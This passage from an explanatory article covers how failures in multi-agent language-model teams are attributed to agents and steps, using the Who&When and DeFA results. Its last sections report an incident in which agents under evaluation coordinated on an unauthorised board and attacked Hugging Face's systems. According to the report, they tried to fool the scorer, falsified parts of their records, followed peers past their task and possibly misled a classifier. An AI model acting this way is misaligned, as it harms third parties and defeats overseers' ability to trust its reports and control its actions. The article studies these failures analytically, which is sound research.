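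The researcher must also decide whether to assign credit to agents or to policies. In the door example, the Shapley values are 4 for A and 1 each for B and C. If B and C run the same network, removing it removes both agents, so the calculation has only two players, A's policy and the shared one. The team earns 6 with both policies and nothing with either alone, so each policy's Shapley value is 3. The shared policy therefore receives 1 more than B and C receive in total as separate agents, for the same behaviour.

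## Language-model agents that run as many copies of one policy

In many teams of language-model agents, every member runs the same network, whereas in the door example agents B and C could share a network while A had its own. A language model predicts how a text continues. An agent built on one receives a text containing its task and a record of what has happened so far, and acts by writing more text, such as a web search or a message to another agent. The model's weights are the policy, and the text it receives is its observation. A developer makes one copy a "planner" and another a "programmer" by giving them different instructions and tools, much as one entry in the observations of OpenAI's hide-and-seek network indicated which team it was on.

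*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two top-ten rankings had in common. One agent, WebSurfer, retrieved a table at step 12. At step 16, another, Assistant, compared the rankings but replaced the tenth-place film, *Demon Slayer*, with the one below it. The team answered five, but the correct answer was six. The example comes from a collection of logs, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the teams in it ran on GPT-4o. WebSurfer and Assistant therefore had the same policy, and blaming Assistant identifies a role without explaining the mistake.

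### Replaying one decision

The mistake at step 16 could have come from four sources:

- The model's weights might make it prone to misreading long tables.
- Assistant's instructions might have told it to answer briefly, which would discourage checking.
- Its accumulated context, meaning everything it had read and written during the task, might have contained a badly formatted table or an earlier mistake of its own.
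- A message from another agent might have wrongly listed the top ten.

Messages from other agents are part of the context, since the network receives everything as one text. But they are worth separating from the rest, because the cause of a behaviour may lie in the context of the agent that wrote the message.

A researcher with the full log can test each source by replaying the decision. She restores the text as it stood just before step 16, changes one source, and has the model choose its action again.

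| Source | What to change | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Give the same text to another model or checkpoint | The text includes the first model's reasoning, which the new model may simply continue |
| Instructions | Replace Assistant's instructions with neutral ones | Earlier steps still reflect the original instructions |
| Accumulated context | Correct or remove one earlier entry | Later entries may repeat the same information |
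| Messages | Delete or alter what another agent wrote | Assistant may already have copied it into its notes |

Restarting from the point where the source first entered the text avoids most of these complications, but the other agents may then also act differently, so the result includes effects that pass through them.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the researcher has to replay each version of the text many times. Suppose Assistant leaves out the film in 80 of 100 replays of the original text, in 78 after she deletes the other agents' messages, and in 10 after she reformats the table. The table's format would be the main cause. If Assistant left out the film in only 3 of 100 replays of the original text, the mistake would be mostly due to chance.

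Swapping the model can show whether the mistake is specific to GPT-4o, but not why Assistant made it when another agent in the team did not, because both have the same weights. A variant of the message test presents the same words as a web page instead of a message. If the agent still acts on them, their content mattered more than who sent them.

### Labelling the decisive error

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of logs from 184 failed attempts at questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. An algorithm assembled a separate team of agents for each of 126 attempts. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

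Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn failure into success, and they hold the agent that made the earliest such mistake responsible. Their definition keeps the steps before the mistake as they were and adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in nearly every failure, because the team will succeed if all its later steps are correct and the task is still possible.

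If the later agents instead act as they normally would, some failures have no decisive error. For example, one agent might misread a number and another might later make an unrelated arithmetic mistake. Correcting only one of these errors would leave the answer wrong, just as no agent in the idle team could have obtained the prize alone.

Three experts divided the logs between them. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the step, gave a reason, and noted whether they were uncertain. They were uncertain in 15% to 30% of cases, and discussed those until everyone agreed. They then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. The experts read the logs and did not rerun the teams, so each label is their judgement of what a correction would have changed.

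Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could find the errors. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate method for identifying the agent at fault, at 53.5%, while reading step by step was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%.

These figures average the results for both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the question. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would name the right agent 20.6% of the time and the right step 11.6% of the time. The best method for finding the step was only slightly better than chance.

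*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may act many times. A method can therefore choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying agents but the worst for identifying steps.

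Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods are more useful for finding patterns across many logs. All three attributed Magentic-One's failures to WebSurfer more often than to any other agent, as the experts did. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, but a method that attributed every failure to WebSurfer would also match the experts on this measure.

### Newer methods on the same logs

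Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with newer models on all 184 logs. They also tested their own method, DeFA, and several other recent ones. Among these were ErrorProbe, which traces backwards from signs of failure, and CockpitHAT, which combines the outputs of several model-based analysts. The table shows the results with one of the newer models, GLM-5.2. The GPT-4o figures are averages of the 2025 results for the two kinds of team, weighted by number of logs, from tests that did not supply the correct answer.

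| Method | GPT-4o: agent | GPT-4o: step | GLM-5.2: agent | GLM-5.2: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51.9% | 10.4% | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 28.1% | 13.2% | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving | 32.0% | 13.5% | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| ErrorProbe | – | – | 59.8% | 43.5% |
| CockpitHAT | – | – | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| DeFA | – | – | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Some of the progress comes from the model, since the three original methods all improved. GPT-4o did better on some of these tests when given the correct answer, but its step-level accuracy stayed below 20%. However, the logs and labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them.

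DeFA first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces how their effects spread, and has the model choose the decisive error. When Deng and colleagues removed the links showing how errors spread but kept the same list of steps, step-level accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The links therefore helped the model choose among the suspicious steps.

In about 17% of logs, the correct step was not among the candidates, so the final choice could not be right. Bayes' rule has the same problem when the true policy is missing from the list. Accuracy was only 17.2% for logs of 33 to 130 steps, where automated help would save the most work.

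DeFA has the model judge whether a correction would have led to success, without carrying it out. Deng and colleagues cite other methods, including REFLECT and CausalFlow, that change a step, rerun the agents and observe the result. Reruns take more computation and require a working copy of the agents' environment, but they test whether correcting the step labelled as the decisive error leads to success.

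Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark of 12,326 failures, obtains its labels by intervention. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. This is better evidence for a label than an expert's reading of a log, although language-model runs can also fail by chance. Rerunning the original several times from the same point, without the error, would show how often that happens.

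On 300 of these logs, DeFA identified the right step in 80.3% of cases with GLM-5.2, compared with 72.0% for CockpitHAT. These logs are much easier than those in Who&When, so the scores are not evidence of progress since then. GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on them just by reading the whole log at once.

A single label can also be too simple. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats attribution as a task with multiple perspectives. It asks models to explain each step that contributed to the failure and what the agent should have done instead. This suits cases like the misread number and the arithmetic mistake, where both errors need correcting.

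### Seven hundred participants and two models

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

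OpenAI was testing the agents on separate tasks, not training them through self-play. But about 95% of the participants ran one unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so several lessons about shared weights still apply.

The 700 participants ran two models and read the same board, so they don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about how language models behave. The 95% share alone doesn't show that the research model was more inclined to attack. That would require comparing it with the model's share of all the agents that had the same opportunity.

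Copies of a policy can also have the same idea without communicating. One agent set up a mailbox, a folder on the board where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent did the same, and Wijk and colleagues believe it invented the idea independently. The similarity between these two mailboxes is not evidence of copying, but a later agent left such evidence when it inspected a mailbox and wrote that it would use this "new convention".

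Agents that share weights can also take on very different roles. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with it. If both agents ran the research model, the difference between them must come from their budgets, contexts, the messages they received or chance.

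### Evidence about the agents' motives

Each of the other three sources probably contributed to the attack. The agents' instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way. Agents given one of these tasks usually looked for ways to cheat.

The agents' contexts included the benchmark's published description, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their records and reject solutions obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check. Some agents had already seen the answer to their own task and thought this would disqualify them, so some of them volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs.

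Messages seem to have spread the attack. After an agent reported a breakthrough on the board, participation among the agents active there rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. But the report also made the attack look more likely to succeed, so agents may have joined for that reason rather than because others asked for help. Researchers could separate these influences by replaying the episode with the report kept and the other agents' requests for help deleted.

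Wijk and colleagues inferred motives mainly from the agents' reasoning records, the text each agent wrote before acting. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed for each:

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
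| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring without a definite aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer so that they could fool it, not to steal answers, but did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

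The records also indicate that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent cited both the impossible task and its peers, but as with the language models that set prices, the stated reasons may not have determined its action. Replaying the decision with a solvable task, and again without evidence that other agents were taking part, would test each reason.

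Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the classifier creates another problem because some of the attackers ran the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the classifier often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it deliberately misled them. Repeating the classification with an unrelated model would show which results depend on the classifier.

### What the investigators could not establish

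Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the researchers' records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. But many records had gaps, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records. The falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, and more skilful ones might have escaped notice.

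The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Since they could not replay its decisions, their evidence for what caused those decisions comes mostly from records and timing. Their investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

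OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models ran with reduced safeguards. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI claims that its product guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the absence of those guardrails helps explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why the agents chose to attack.

Training may explain that choice. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the technical report concludes that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, and that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board.

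METR has called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. If OpenAI kept checkpoints from before and after the behaviour emerged, a researcher could give both the same instructions and messages in a closed simulation and count how often each joined an attack. If the later checkpoint joined far more often, the researcher could retrain from the earlier one without the suspected tasks to test whether those tasks caused the increase.
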